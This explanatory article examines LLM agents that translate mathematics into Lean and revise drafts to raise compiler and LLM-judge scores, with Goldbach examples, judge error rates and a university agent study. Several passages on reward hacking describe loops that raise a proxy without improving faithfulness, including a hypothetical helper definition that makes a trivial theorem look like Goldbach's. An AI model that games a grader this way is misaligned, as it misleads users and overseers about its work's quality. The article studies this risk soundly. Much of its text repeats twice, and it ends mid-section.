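# Self-improving LLM agents that revise their outputs to raise a judge's score

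## How an agent translates, compiles, scores and revises

Some AI agents use large language models (LLMs) both to write answers and to grade them. The agent drafts an answer, a model scores it against a written standard, and the agent uses the result to revise the draft. This cycle repeats until the score is high enough or the budget runs out. People build such loops for essays, computer programs and the prompts that steer other models. Translating mathematics into code is a particularly good setting for studying these loops because a strict mechanical test supplements the model's judgment. The main worry in all these uses is that the score can go up while the answer gets no better, or gets worse.

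Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and formal proofs (Taylor 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). A proof assistant is a program that checks such proofs down to the rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Autoformalisation is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical writing into formal code such as Lean, and Hales calls it a practical reality as of 2026. People took about 20 work-years to write the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, whereas Anthropic's autoformalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

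Most of what follows concerns a smaller task, statement autoformalisation, in which the agent translates a claim and leaves its proof aside.

### Three drafts of one sentence

Suppose the source sentence is "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes", which mathematicians know as Goldbach's conjecture. The agent writes a first draft:

```
theorem two_primes (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) (h2 : 2 < n) :
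    ∃ p q : Nat.Prime, n = p + q := by sorry
```

The brackets introduce a natural number n and the assumptions that n is even and greater than 2. The claim after the colon is that there exist p and q that add up to n. The agent then runs the compile check, which tests whether the code is well formed and whether every object in it has the right type. Draft 1 fails because it uses `Nat.Prime` as a collection from which to draw p and q, whereas in Mathlib it is a property of a number. Lean returns an error message that gives the location of the mistake.

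The agent reads the message and rewrites the line:

```
theorem two_primes (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ n = p + q := by sorry
```

Draft 2 compiles, but it drops the condition that n exceeds 2. It is now false, because it covers 0 and 2, and neither is a sum of two primes (the smallest such sum is 4). Lean accepts it anyway because it ends with `sorry`, which the Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* describes as a temporary placeholder for an incomplete proof. Lean gives a warning for `sorry` but lets the code through. Systems that translate only statements end every output with `sorry`.

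People make the same mistake. On the Lean community's chat, Ericson, Best and Mehta (2020) discussed a textbook exercise that omitted "greater than 2" from the conjecture. Mehta had built a Lean puzzle on the topic, for fun, about checking the statement one is trying to prove.

A judge is a language model that grades an output against a rubric. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) includes one such rubric. The judge receives the original sentence, the Lean code and the result of the compile check, and it returns a grade from 0 to 10. Code that fails to compile can get at most 3. Code that compiles gets 4 to 6 if it means something materially different from the source, 7 or 8 if there is a noticeable mismatch, 9 if the mismatch is tiny and 10 if it matches. Only a 9 or a 10 counts as faithful, meaning that the code states the same claim as the source.

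Draft 2 belongs in the 4-to-6 band. Say that the judge gives it a 5 and adds a reason: the source restricts the claim to even numbers greater than 2, and the code omits this. The agent puts the condition back:

```
theorem two_primes (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) (h2 : 2 < n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ n = p + q := by sorry
```

Draft 3 compiles, the judge gives it a 10, and the loop stops.

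### Why the compiler is not enough

The compile check takes only the code as input, so it can't check the code against the English sentence. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Compilation* that Lean certifies the theorem the model wrote, which may not be the one the user meant. In all eight systems they compared, the share of outputs that compiled exceeded the share that judges accepted as faithful, by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points.

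Requiring a proof as well would catch draft 2, since Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, makes this point with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number. The statement compiles, but it is false, so no proof of it will. A proof requirement would still miss the many mistranslations that are true. If a draft said "two odd numbers" where the source has "two primes", the agent could prove the wrong theorem in a few lines. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating translations, lists a valid proof of a statement that differs from the source as the standard false positive of the compile rate.

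It happens at scale, too. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. By Xena's count, around 38 of those pieces of code do not state the main theorem of their paper at all. (OpenAI never claimed that they did.)

So careful people check separately that the code states the intended theorem. When Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) treated "the library compiles" and "the code proves the correct statement" as different criteria. The second was much easier to check because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly.

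With a trusted reference translation like this, software can do much of the comparison even when the wording differs. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, count two Lean statements as equivalent if each follows from the other by a short proof. A language model proposes the proofs and Lean checks them. In one of their pairs, one statement is "the size of the group is even" and the other is "the size of the group leaves remainder 0 on division by 2". In a test on 200 expert-labelled pairs, all of the pairs that the method classified as equivalent were in fact equivalent, compared with about 71% for the best earlier method.

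Usually there is no reference translation, though. Textbooks contain no Lean code, and the agent would not be needed if someone had already translated the sentence. Human experts can read the draft instead, but this is slow, and sometimes very slow. Xena mentions, for example, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that rests on over 10,000 lines of new definitions. This is the reason for using a reference-free judge, a model that is given the source and the output but no correct answer.

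Such a judge can go wrong in two directions. A false acceptance passes a wrong output, and a false rejection fails a correct one. Zhang and colleagues report an example of each:

- One output stated that every contractible space is connected and has trivial homotopy groups. Every human reviewer who scored it accepted it, and the judge Gemini-2.5-Pro gave it a 5.
- Another output concerned the map that sends x to (x, 1). It stated that the map is injective and left the fact that it is a homomorphism to Mathlib's type for such maps. Both judges gave it a 10. Two of three human reviewers rejected it.

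The second case is arguable, since the third reviewer sided with the judges, and a judge's reported error rate may include cases like it. Other errors are less excusable. Liu and colleagues complain that LLM graders give different answers on different runs, depend heavily on the prompt, and misjudge both small changes that matter and large changes that don't.

### What improves

The agent in the example was self-improving only in the sense that it improved its draft. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour, did not change. Everything the agent learned about Goldbach's conjecture was in its context, the text it was reading at the time, so it could drop the same condition again in a fresh context. This is called in-context revision. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), gives Self-Refine as the standard example, in which a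 model comments on its own output and rewrites it without further training.

Other systems carry changes over to later tasks. In some, the agent rewrites its own prompt or program. In others, a model's verdicts on its own answers become the reward in further training, which changes its weights. A mistaken verdict then does more damage, because it affects every later answer instead of one draft.

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) restates an old objection to in-context revision, that a model that can find the errors in its answer should have written the right answer to begin with. This is easy to answer for the step from draft 1 to draft 2, because Lean's error message contained information that the model did not have while it was writing. It is harder to answer for the step from draft 2 to draft 3, since the judge may be the same model with a different prompt.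 Checking a statement for missing conditions is plausibly easier than writing one without omissions, so a second look can still help. But Li and colleagues cite several studies in which models that corrected themselves without outside help often failed to improve their reasoning, and they recommend adding external validation.

### Proxies and reward hacking

The user wants a faithful translation, but there is no easy, direct way to measure faithfulness. The agent therefore works towards a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the quality the user wants. The compile check is a crude proxy for faithfulness, and the judge's grade is a better one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that with an AI judge, the target becomes one model's approximation of what people value, including its blind spots.

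Reward hacking means raising the proxy without raising the quality it stands for, or while lowering that quality. Wang and colleagues connect it to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write mostly about training, where the weights shift towards whatever scores well. A revision loop can produce reward hacking with fixed weights, by trying drafts and keeping those that score well.

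In the invented example, draft 2 passed the compile check that draft 1 had failed, but it lost a condition that draft 1 had translated correctly. The judge caught that error. A judge might have more trouble with a draft that defines its own property `IsPrime`, makes it true of every positive number, and then states that each even number greater than 2 is a sum of two numbers with `IsPrime`. The last line looks like Goldbach's conjecture but is trivially true. The rubric in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* requires the judge to reject helper definitions that only make the final theorem appear to match. If some wrong drafts score well, a loop that searches for high scores will sometimes find them, even if the agent has no intention to cheat.

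### Measuring, choosing and guiding

People use a judge's score to evaluate finished outputs, for instance when comparing two translation systems. They also use it to choose among candidates. In best-of-n sampling, the agent draws n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. A third use is to guide revision, as in the example.

Researchers usually test a judge by collecting outputs, asking humans and the judge to grade them, and reporting how often the two agree. High agreement does not establish that the judge is safe to use in a loop where an agent revises its outputs to raise the judge's score.

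## How an agent translates, compiles, scores and revises

Some AI agents use large language models (LLMs) both to write text and to grade it. The agent drafts an answer, a model scores the draft against a written standard, and the agent uses the result to revise it. The cycle repeats until the score is high enough or the budget runs out. People build such loops for essays, computer programs and the prompts that steer other models. Translating mathematics into code is a particularly good place to study them because a strict mechanical test runs alongside the model's judgment. The main worry in every use is that the score can go up while the answer gets no better, or gets worse.

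Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing precise definitions, statements and formal proofs (Taylor 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). A proof assistant checks such proofs down to the rules of logic. Lean's main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Autoformalisation is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical writing into Lean or similar code, and Hales calls it a practical reality as of 2026. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took people about 20 work-years, whereas Anthropic's autoformalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. In statement autoformalisation, a smaller version of the task, the agent translates a claim but not its proof.

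### Three drafts of one sentence

Suppose the source sentence is "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes", which mathematicians know as Goldbach's conjecture. The agent writes a first draft:

```
theorem two_primes (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) (h2 : 2 < n) :
    ∃ p q : Nat.Prime, n = p + q := by sorry
```

The brackets introduce a natural number n and two assumptions, that n is even and that n exceeds 2. The claim after the last bracket is that there exist p and q that add up to n. The agent then runs the compile check, which tests whether the code is well formed and whether every object in it has the right type. Draft 1 fails because it uses `Nat.Prime` as a collection from which to draw p and q, when in Mathlib it is a property of a number. Lean returns an error message that reports the error's location.

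The agent reads the message and rewrites the theorem:

```
theorem two_primes (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ n = p + q := by sorry
```

Draft 2 compiles, but it has lost the condition that n exceeds 2. It is now false because it covers 0 and 2, and neither is a sum of two primes (the smallest such sum is 4). Lean still accepts it because it ends in `sorry`, which the Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* describes as a temporary placeholder for an incomplete proof. Lean gives a warning about `sorry` but still compiles the code, which suits an agent that only has to write the statement, not prove it.

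People make the same mistake. On the Lean community's chat, Ericson, Best and Mehta (2020) discussed an exercise that omitted "greater than 2" from the conjecture. Mehta had made a puzzle on the topic for fun, about checking the statement one is trying to prove.

A judge is a language model that grades an output against a rubric, and *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a real example. Its judge receives the original sentence, the Lean code and the result of the compile check, and returns a grade from 0 to 10. Code that fails to compile can get at most 3. Grades 4 to 6 are for code that compiles but means something materially different, 7 and 8 for a noticeable mismatch, 9 for a tiny one and 10 for a match. Only a 9 or a 10 counts as faithful, meaning the code states the same claim as the source.

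Draft 2 belongs in the 4-to-6 band. Say that the judge gives it a 5 and adds a reason: the source restricts the claim to even numbers greater than 2, and the code omits this. The agent puts the condition back:

```
theorem two_primes (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) (h2 : 2 < n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ n = p + q := by sorry
```

Draft 3 compiles, the judge gives it a 10, and the loop stops.

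### Why the compiler is not enough

The compile check takes only the code as input, so it cannot compare the code with the English sentence. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Compilation* that Lean certifies the theorem the model wrote, which may not be the one the user meant. In all eight systems they compared, the share of outputs that compiled was higher than the share their judges accepted as faithful, by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points.

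Requiring a proof as well would catch draft 2, since Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that overlooks the 0 among Lean's natural numbers. The statement compiles, but no proof of it will. But many mistranslations are true, and requiring a proof would not catch them. If a draft said "two odd numbers" where the source has "two primes", the agent could prove it in a few lines and would still have the wrong theorem. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating translations, says that compile rates produce false positives in this way, when the proof checks but the statement differs from the source.

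Code and text also come apart in published work. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Among the 290 theorems that had some, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not even state the main theorem of the paper. (OpenAI never claimed that it did.)

Careful people check a theorem's statement separately from whether its proof compiles. When Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) treated "the library compiles" and "the code proves the correct statement" as different criteria. The second was much easier to check because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

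With a trusted reference translation like this, software can do much of the comparing even when the wording differs. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts two Lean statements as equivalent if each follows from the other by a short proof. A language model proposes the proofs and Lean checks them. In one pair from the paper, the first statement says that a group's size is even and the second says that it leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. In a test on 200 pairs labelled by experts, 100% of the pairs this method classified as equivalent were equivalent, compared with about 71% for the best earlier method.

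Usually, though, there is no reference translation. A textbook contains no Lean code, and if someone had already translated the sentence, the agent would not be needed. Human experts can read the draft instead, but this is slow, and sometimes very slow. For example, Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that rests on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Agents therefore use a reference-free judge, a model that sees the source and the output but no correct answer.

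Such a judge can go wrong in two directions. A false acceptance passes a wrong output, and a false rejection fails a correct one. Zhang and colleagues report an example of each:

- One output stated that every contractible space is connected and has trivial homotopy groups. Every human reviewer who scored it accepted it, and one of the two judges, Gemini-2.5-Pro, gave it a 5.
- Another output concerned the map that sends x to (x, 1). It stated that the map is injective and left the fact that it is a homomorphism to Mathlib's type for such maps. Both judges gave it a 10. Two of three human reviewers rejected it.

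The second case is arguable because the third reviewer sided with the judges, so a judge's reported error rate may include disputable cases. Other errors are less excusable. Liu and colleagues criticize LLM graders for being inconsistent, depending heavily on the prompt, and misjudging small but important changes and large but trivial ones.

### What improves

"Self-improving" overstates what happened in the example, because the agent improved its draft without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's behaviour. Everything the agent learned about Goldbach's conjecture was in its context, the text it was reading at the time, so in a fresh context it could drop the same condition again. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes an early example of this in-context revision, Self-Refine, in which a model comments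 on its own output and rewrites it with no further training.

Other systems carry changes over to later tasks. In some, the agent rewrites its own prompt or program and keeps the new version. In others, a model's verdicts on its own answers become the reward in further training, which changes its weights. A mistaken verdict can do more damage in these systems because it affects later answers as well as the current draft.

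Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, restate a familiar objection to self-revision, that a model that knows where its answer is wrong should have written the right one to begin with. This is easy to answer for the step from draft 1 to draft 2, because Lean's error message contained information the model did not have while writing. It is harder to answer for the step from draft 2 to draft 3, since the judge may be the same model with a different prompt. Checking a statement for missing conditions is plausibly easier than writing one without omissions, so a second look can still help. But Li and colleagues cite research in which self-correction often failed to improve models' reasoning, and they suggest adding external validation.

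### Proxies and reward hacking

The user wants a faithful translation, but nobody can measure faithfulness directly and with little effort. The agent therefore works towards a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for faithfulness. The compile check is a crude proxy, and the judge's grade is a better one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that with an AI judge, the target becomes one model's approximation of what people value, including its blind spots.

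Reward hacking means raising the proxy without improving the quality it stands for, or while making that quality worse. Wang and colleagues connect it to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write mostly about training, where the weights shift towards whatever scores well. A revision loop can also hack the reward with fixed weights, by trying drafts and keeping those that score well.

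In the invented example, draft 2 passed the compile check that draft 1 had failed, but it lost a condition that draft 1 had translated correctly. The judge caught the error. It might have more trouble with a draft that first defines its own property `IsPrime`, makes it true of every positive number, and then states that each even number greater than 2 is a sum of two numbers with `IsPrime`. The last line reads like Goldbach's conjecture but means only that each of these even numbers is a sum of two positive numbers. Under the rubric in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, the judge must not accept helper definitions that merely make the final theorem appear to match. If some wrong drafts score well, a loop that searches for high scores will sometimes find them, even without any intention to cheat.

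### Measuring, choosing and guiding

People use a judge's score in three ways. They use it to measure finished outputs, for instance to compare two translation systems. They use it to choose among candidates, as in best-of-n sampling, where the agent draws n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. They also use it to guide revision, as in the example.

Researchers usually evaluate a judge by having humans and the judge grade the same outputs and reporting how often the two agree. A judge with high agreement may be safe to build into a revision loop, but the agreement rate does not show that it is.

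A judge must detect finer differences to choose among ten drafts by one model than to tell two models apart. Zhou and colleagues tested ten judges, including 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Critic, on mathematics, coding and instruction-following. On RewardBench, a standard test of judges, the smaller version was only about 4% less accurate than the larger. When the two had to pick the best of ten answers, the larger version achieved 18% of the possible gain over the model's default answer and the smaller achieved 4%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that RewardBench overstates the ability of small judges because it pairs answers from different models, so formatting and style can indicate which answer is better.

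Guiding a revision is harder still, because the judge's reason has to be right as well as its grade. Had the judge given draft 2 a 5 and blamed the variable names, human graders would have agreed with the 5, but the agent would have renamed its variables instead of fixing the real fault. Zhou and colleagues tested this use too. They had models revise one answer nine times in response to a judge's critiques, and compared the result with the better of two simpler methods: taking the default answer, or letting the judge pick from ten separate answers. For all six judges that could take part, revision did slightly worse on average. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier with at most 70 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the best current judges, but it does show that a judge can have one of the three abilities without having them all.

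Repeated submissions also give a wrong translation more chances to pass. A judge that passes 5% of wrong translations is quite good for measurement. But if an agent resubmits after every rejection, the chance that at least one of ten wrong drafts passes is about 40%, assuming the judge's errors are independent. A false rejection lowers the system's score by a point in measurement, while in a loop it sends a correct draft back for a rewrite that may break it.

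*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) distinguishes a judge that evaluates systems from a judge that works as a component inside one. The paper is about search engines and the question-answering systems built on them. Dietz argues that agreement with humans is evidence of a judge's reliability only on systems like those in the validation sample, which mostly did not include systems with a judge inside them. Dietz does not object to using a judge as a component, and re-ranking search results with one has produced real gains under human assessment. The problem arises when the same judge, or a similar one, also reports the final score. If the top 20 results of a ranking formula defined what counts as relevant, that formula would get a perfect score whatever its quality. Similarly, the Goldbach agent's loop stops when the judge gives a 9 or a 10, so every draft that leaves the loop this way is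 guaranteed a high final grade from that judge.

The obvious remedy is a held-out check, a measure of quality that neither the agent nor the judge sees and that nobody optimises. The easiest version is a second judge from another company. Zhang and colleagues caution that different LLMs tend to make correlated errors, so agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. Dietz adds that developers can build any automatic safeguard into the next system, and therefore wants fresh human judgments in every round of evaluation. That is demanding for a single team with one agent, but the team can at least keep its second judge out of the loop.

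## A Lean translation agent judged once, at the end

Researchers at the University of California, Riverside have built a Lean translation agent. Two judges grade its final statement after it has finished, and the agent receives no feedback from them. The judges' error rates on this agent's work therefore show how accurate they are before anyone optimises against them.

The agent has gone through several versions. A 2025 workshop abstract, *Agentic Lean Auformalization (ALA)*, describes a general-purpose model working with a second model trained on Lean. It reports 52% accuracy with fewer than 13 tool calls. The highest accuracy reported for Lean-trained models on graduate-level theorems was then 22.5%. The *ALA* poster, by Gallardo, Raissi and colleagues, gives about 70% for the best configuration, so the early figures are rough. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*,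 from April 2026, reports 60.5% on 400 theorems. The fullest account is the October 2026 revision of *Beyond Compilation*, in which Zhang and colleagues use 227 university-level statements from four open textbooks on real analysis, complex analysis, topology and algebra. The numbers below come from that paper unless another is named.

### How a run goes

The agent is GPT-5.2 with tools. It can get a first draft from Herald, a smaller model trained on Lean. It can write a Lean file, compile it and read the error messages. It can also look up the type and definition of a Mathlib name, get suggestions for a name that Lean doesn't recognise, and search the web. Its instructions are to translate without proving anything, to end with `sorry`, and not to invent definitions.

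One published run concerns a statement about polynomials. The agent wrote a draft and compiled it, then looked up `Polynomial.IsConstant`, `Polynomial.eval`, `Polynomial.isConstant` and `Polynomial.natDegree`, apparently to find Mathlib's word for "constant". It then rewrote the theorem to say that the polynomial's degree is not 0, and compiled again. The run took eight steps.

A run ends as soon as the code compiles. It also ends after 24 steps or when the agent declares success, though the program refuses that declaration if the latest compile check failed. The prompt asks the agent to check the meaning before it finishes, but nothing enforces this. In the Goldbach example, the run would have stopped at draft 2, which compiles but drops the condition that n exceeds 2.

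Then the judges come in. Zhang and colleagues accept an output if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro give it at least 9 out of 10, using the rubric described earlier. GPT-5.2 is thus grading its own translations, and one might expect it to be lenient. There is little sign of that. When the researchers ran the same agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini-2.5-Pro instead, GPT-5.2 accepted 148 and 147 outputs, compared with 134 of its own. (This isn't a clean test, since the other two models may simply translate better.)

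Adding Gemini as a second judge makes the test only slightly stricter than using GPT-5.2 alone. Across all the systems and tool settings in the paper, Gemini rejected only 17 of the 1,326 outputs that GPT-5.2 accepted. For the agent with all its tools, Gemini accepted 158 outputs, GPT-5.2 accepted 134, and both accepted 131.

### What humans made of the verdicts

Of the agent's 227 outputs, 198 compiled, and the judges accepted 131 of those. The 67 that compiled but were rejected make up the compile–faithfulness gap of 29.5 percentage points. This was the largest gap of the eight systems compared, but a small gap is not a sign of quality. GPT-5.2 without tools had a gap of only 4 points because most of its outputs never compiled.

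A gap measured by judges could come from bad translations or bad judging. To find out which, the researchers had people grade outputs on both sides of the threshold, using the same 0-to-10 scale. They also audited how Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, translated a random sample of the same statements.

| Outputs | Human reviewers | Judges' verdict upheld |
|---|---|---|
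| Riverside agent, accepted (sample) | 1 | 67 of 70 |
| Riverside agent, compiled but rejected (all) | 3 | 54 of 67 |
| Aristotle, accepted | 3 | 44 of 46 |
| Aristotle, rejected | 3 | 10 of 13 |

Most of the agent's gap therefore comes from real translation errors, which the majority vote found in 54 of the 67 rejections, or 23.8 of the 29.5 points. The judges agreed with the human majority on 54 of 59 outputs in the Aristotle sample, which is the fairest test because it includes both kinds of verdict in their natural proportions.

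These figures also give a rough estimate of the judges' two error rates. If the 95.7% precision in the first row holds for all 131 accepted outputs, about 125 of them are faithful and 6 are not. Adding the 13 faithful and 54 unfaithful outputs among the rejections gives about 138 faithful and 60 unfaithful outputs in total. The judges therefore rejected roughly one in ten faithful outputs (13 of 138) and accepted roughly one in ten unfaithful ones (6 of 60). This second rate, rather than the precision, is the relevant figure for anyone who plans to resubmit rejected drafts.

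The human audits are better than the one in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, where a single expert upheld 135 of 138 acceptances but could see the judges' scores. Zhang and colleagues blinded the later reviews. Still, two of the four reviewers co-wrote the paper, and the reviewers often disagreed. One considered 22 of the agent's 67 rejected outputs faithful, while another considered only 8 of 62 faithful. Three reviewers all graded 44 of the accepted Aristotle translations, and they unanimously approved only 32.

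Lean checks later showed that the majority had also approved at least three unfaithful outputs. One had dropped the hypothesis that a is at most b, which made the statement false. Another, about infinite series, used a Mathlib notion of "sum" that for real numbers implies absolute convergence, which the textbook had not assumed.

### A group containing only the zero matrix

Both the judges and the humans split over one of the agent's errors. The textbook exercise takes a nonempty set G of real n × n matrices that is closed under products and inverses, "i.e., a matrix group", and asks for a proof that G contains the identity matrix. The proof takes one line, since for any A in G, the inverse of A is also in G, and so is their product, which is the identity.

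With the names simplified, the agent's translation amounts to this:

```
theorem one_mem (n : ℕ) (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A B, A ∈ G → B ∈ G → A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A, A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    1 ∈ G := by sorry
```

`A⁻¹` means something different in Lean than it does on paper, although the translation looks word-for-word. On paper, some matrices, such as the zero matrix, have no inverse, so "closed under inverses" implies that every matrix in G has one. In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input, and Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to be the zero matrix.

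Let G contain only the zero matrix. G is nonempty, closed under products because zero times zero is zero, and closed under inverses because the "inverse" of zero is zero. All the hypotheses hold, but G doesn't contain the identity (for n of at least 1), so the Lean theorem is false. The agent needed one more hypothesis, that every matrix in G is invertible.

GPT-5.2 gave this output a 6 and Gemini gave it a 10. The three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. The acceptance rule correctly rejected the output only because it requires both judges to approve.

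Other errors are easier to see. In one exercise, a function g must send every loop in a region to a loop that can shrink to a point. The agent wrote that for every loop in the region, *some* loop exists that can shrink to a point. A loop that stays at a single point always satisfies this, so the agent's version places no restriction on g. Both judges gave that output a 4, but all three reviewers rejected it.

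### What compiler feedback adds

The agent can use drafts from Herald, search (of Mathlib names and the web), and compiler feedback. Zhang and colleagues ran the agent on all 227 statements with every combination of these. Each cell below gives the number of outputs that compiled, the number accepted, and the gap between them.

| Other tools | Without compiler feedback | With compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
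| None | 54 / 45 / 9 | 203 / 127 / 76 |
| Herald drafts | 65 / 56 / 9 | 207 / 122 / 85 |
| Search | 109 / 80 / 29 | 189 / 132 / 57 |
| Both | 121 / 84 / 37 | 198 / 131 / 67 |

The agent depends on compiler feedback, which on its own nearly triples the number of accepted translations, from 45 to 127. Compiler feedback also produces most of the gap between the number of translations that compile and the number accepted. With it, 149 more outputs compiled, but only 82 more were accepted, and 67 more were rejected. The agent was revising its translations to pass a compile check, and slightly under half of its gain on that proxy did not yield more translations with the right meaning.

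This could happen if the agent damaged good translations while fixing errors, or if it got harder statements to compile without translating them correctly. Damage to accepted translations can't explain much. In a statement-by-statement comparison, adding feedback alone gained 90 accepted translations and lost 8, so at most 8 of the 76 outputs in the new gap replaced a translation that had been accepted before. Some losses are expected from just running the agent again. (Adding search to feedback gained 30 and lost 25.) The counts can't rule out cases where the first draft had the right meaning but didn't compile, and the agent lost that meaning while getting it to compile. The stopping rule does nothing to discourage this.

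With feedback already on, search made little difference to the number of accepted outputs, but it cut the gap from 76 to 57 and the number of compile calls by 29%. An agent that looks up what a Mathlib name means has less need to guess until something compiles. Herald's drafts had no measurable effect on faithfulness. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* reports the same ordering on its 400 theorems, with average gains in faithfulness of 32.3 points from feedback, 6.8 from search and 0.9 from Herald.

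A long run is a useful warning sign. Among runs with compiler feedback, the judges accepted 83% of those that finished in one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Presumably this is mostly because hard statements take longer, so it's not evidence that the late steps do harm.

The results also vary a lot between tool settings. The judges accepted 175 of the 227 statements under at least one of the eight settings, but only 27 under all eight. Running all eight and letting the judges pick would raise the acceptance rate from 58% to 77%, but some of that rise would be false acceptances, because the judges would have eight chances to make a mistake on each statement.

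*Aria* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a different agent. The agent breaks a statement into concepts, looks each one up in Mathlib, writes definitions for those that are missing, and assembles the theorem. It gets up to 16 attempts at each piece, with compiler errors as feedback. On FATE-X, a set of algebra problems from PhD qualifying exams and the research literature, repeated attempts raised the share of outputs that compiled from 19% to 69%, and the share that also passed a semantic judge from 14% to 44%. The share that compiled but failed the judge therefore rose from 5% to 25%.

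The results on FATE-H, an easier set, are even stronger evidence against trusting the compile rate. Without the planning stage that breaks statements into concepts, more of Aria's translations compiled (95% against 89%) but fewer were correct (54% against 71%), so a developer who looked only at the compile rate would have removed that stage.

### Better translators, same judge

All of this concerns an agent that was wrong fairly often. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues ran two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on the same statements. Each got one attempt and no tools. They compiled 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, more than the old agent managed with all its tools. Gemini-2.5-Pro was not available for these runs, so GPT-5.2 was the only judge. It accepted 83% of the statements for each model, compared with 21% for its own one-shot translations. (The textbooks are public,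 so the newer models may have seen the statements in training.)

That left 54 outputs that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected. To find out why, the researchers had two newer models review the rejections. Claude Opus 5.5 classified each one with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked the classification. The researchers first tested this review on 69 rejections that humans had already labelled. It caught 47 of the 57 real errors and correctly passed 8 of the 12 faithful outputs. On the seven one-shot systems in the original comparison, it classified 132 of 145 rejections as translation errors, so the judges had mostly been right about those as well.

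For the two newer models, by contrast, the review found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 rejections. It attributed 32 to the judge, 11 to a defective textbook statement, and the remaining 7 to a mixture of the two.

The estimate of 4 may be too low, because Opus 5.5 was reviewing its own work and the review misses about one error in six. Correcting for the misses only raises the estimate to about 5, if the review is as reliable here as it was on the labelled set, and counting everything either reviewer flagged gives 8. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the reviewers. In nine cases GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean proved the two statements equivalent. In one of these cases the two texts were identical, and GPT-5.2 gave one a 10 and the other a 2.

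Most of the mistakes don't look random. GPT-5.2 often rejected a correct translation because it expressed an idea in an unusual way. Sometimes GPT-5.2 got the mathematics wrong. It took 2 points off one translation for using the inverse of a certain permutation, but Lean confirmed that the translation used the right permutation. When the researchers graded the rejected outputs five more times, 37 of the 50 that were not translation errors stayed rejected. Counting a rejection only if Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with it helped only somewhat. This kept the rejections of all four real errors, but also 29 of the other 49 rejections that Sonnet graded.

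Four of those 11 rejections involve statements that are false as written in the textbook. For three of them, Opus added the missing hypothesis, and GPT-5.2 rejected the repair while giving GPT-6 Astra's literal translation a 10. On the fourth, it did the reverse. It's not obvious whether a judge should prefer the literal translation or the repair, but it should be consistent.

### Why a rejection means less when the translator is good

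GPT-5.2 need not have become a worse judge when it judged better translators. The same result follows from base rates, as in medical screening, where most positive tests for a rare disease are false alarms.

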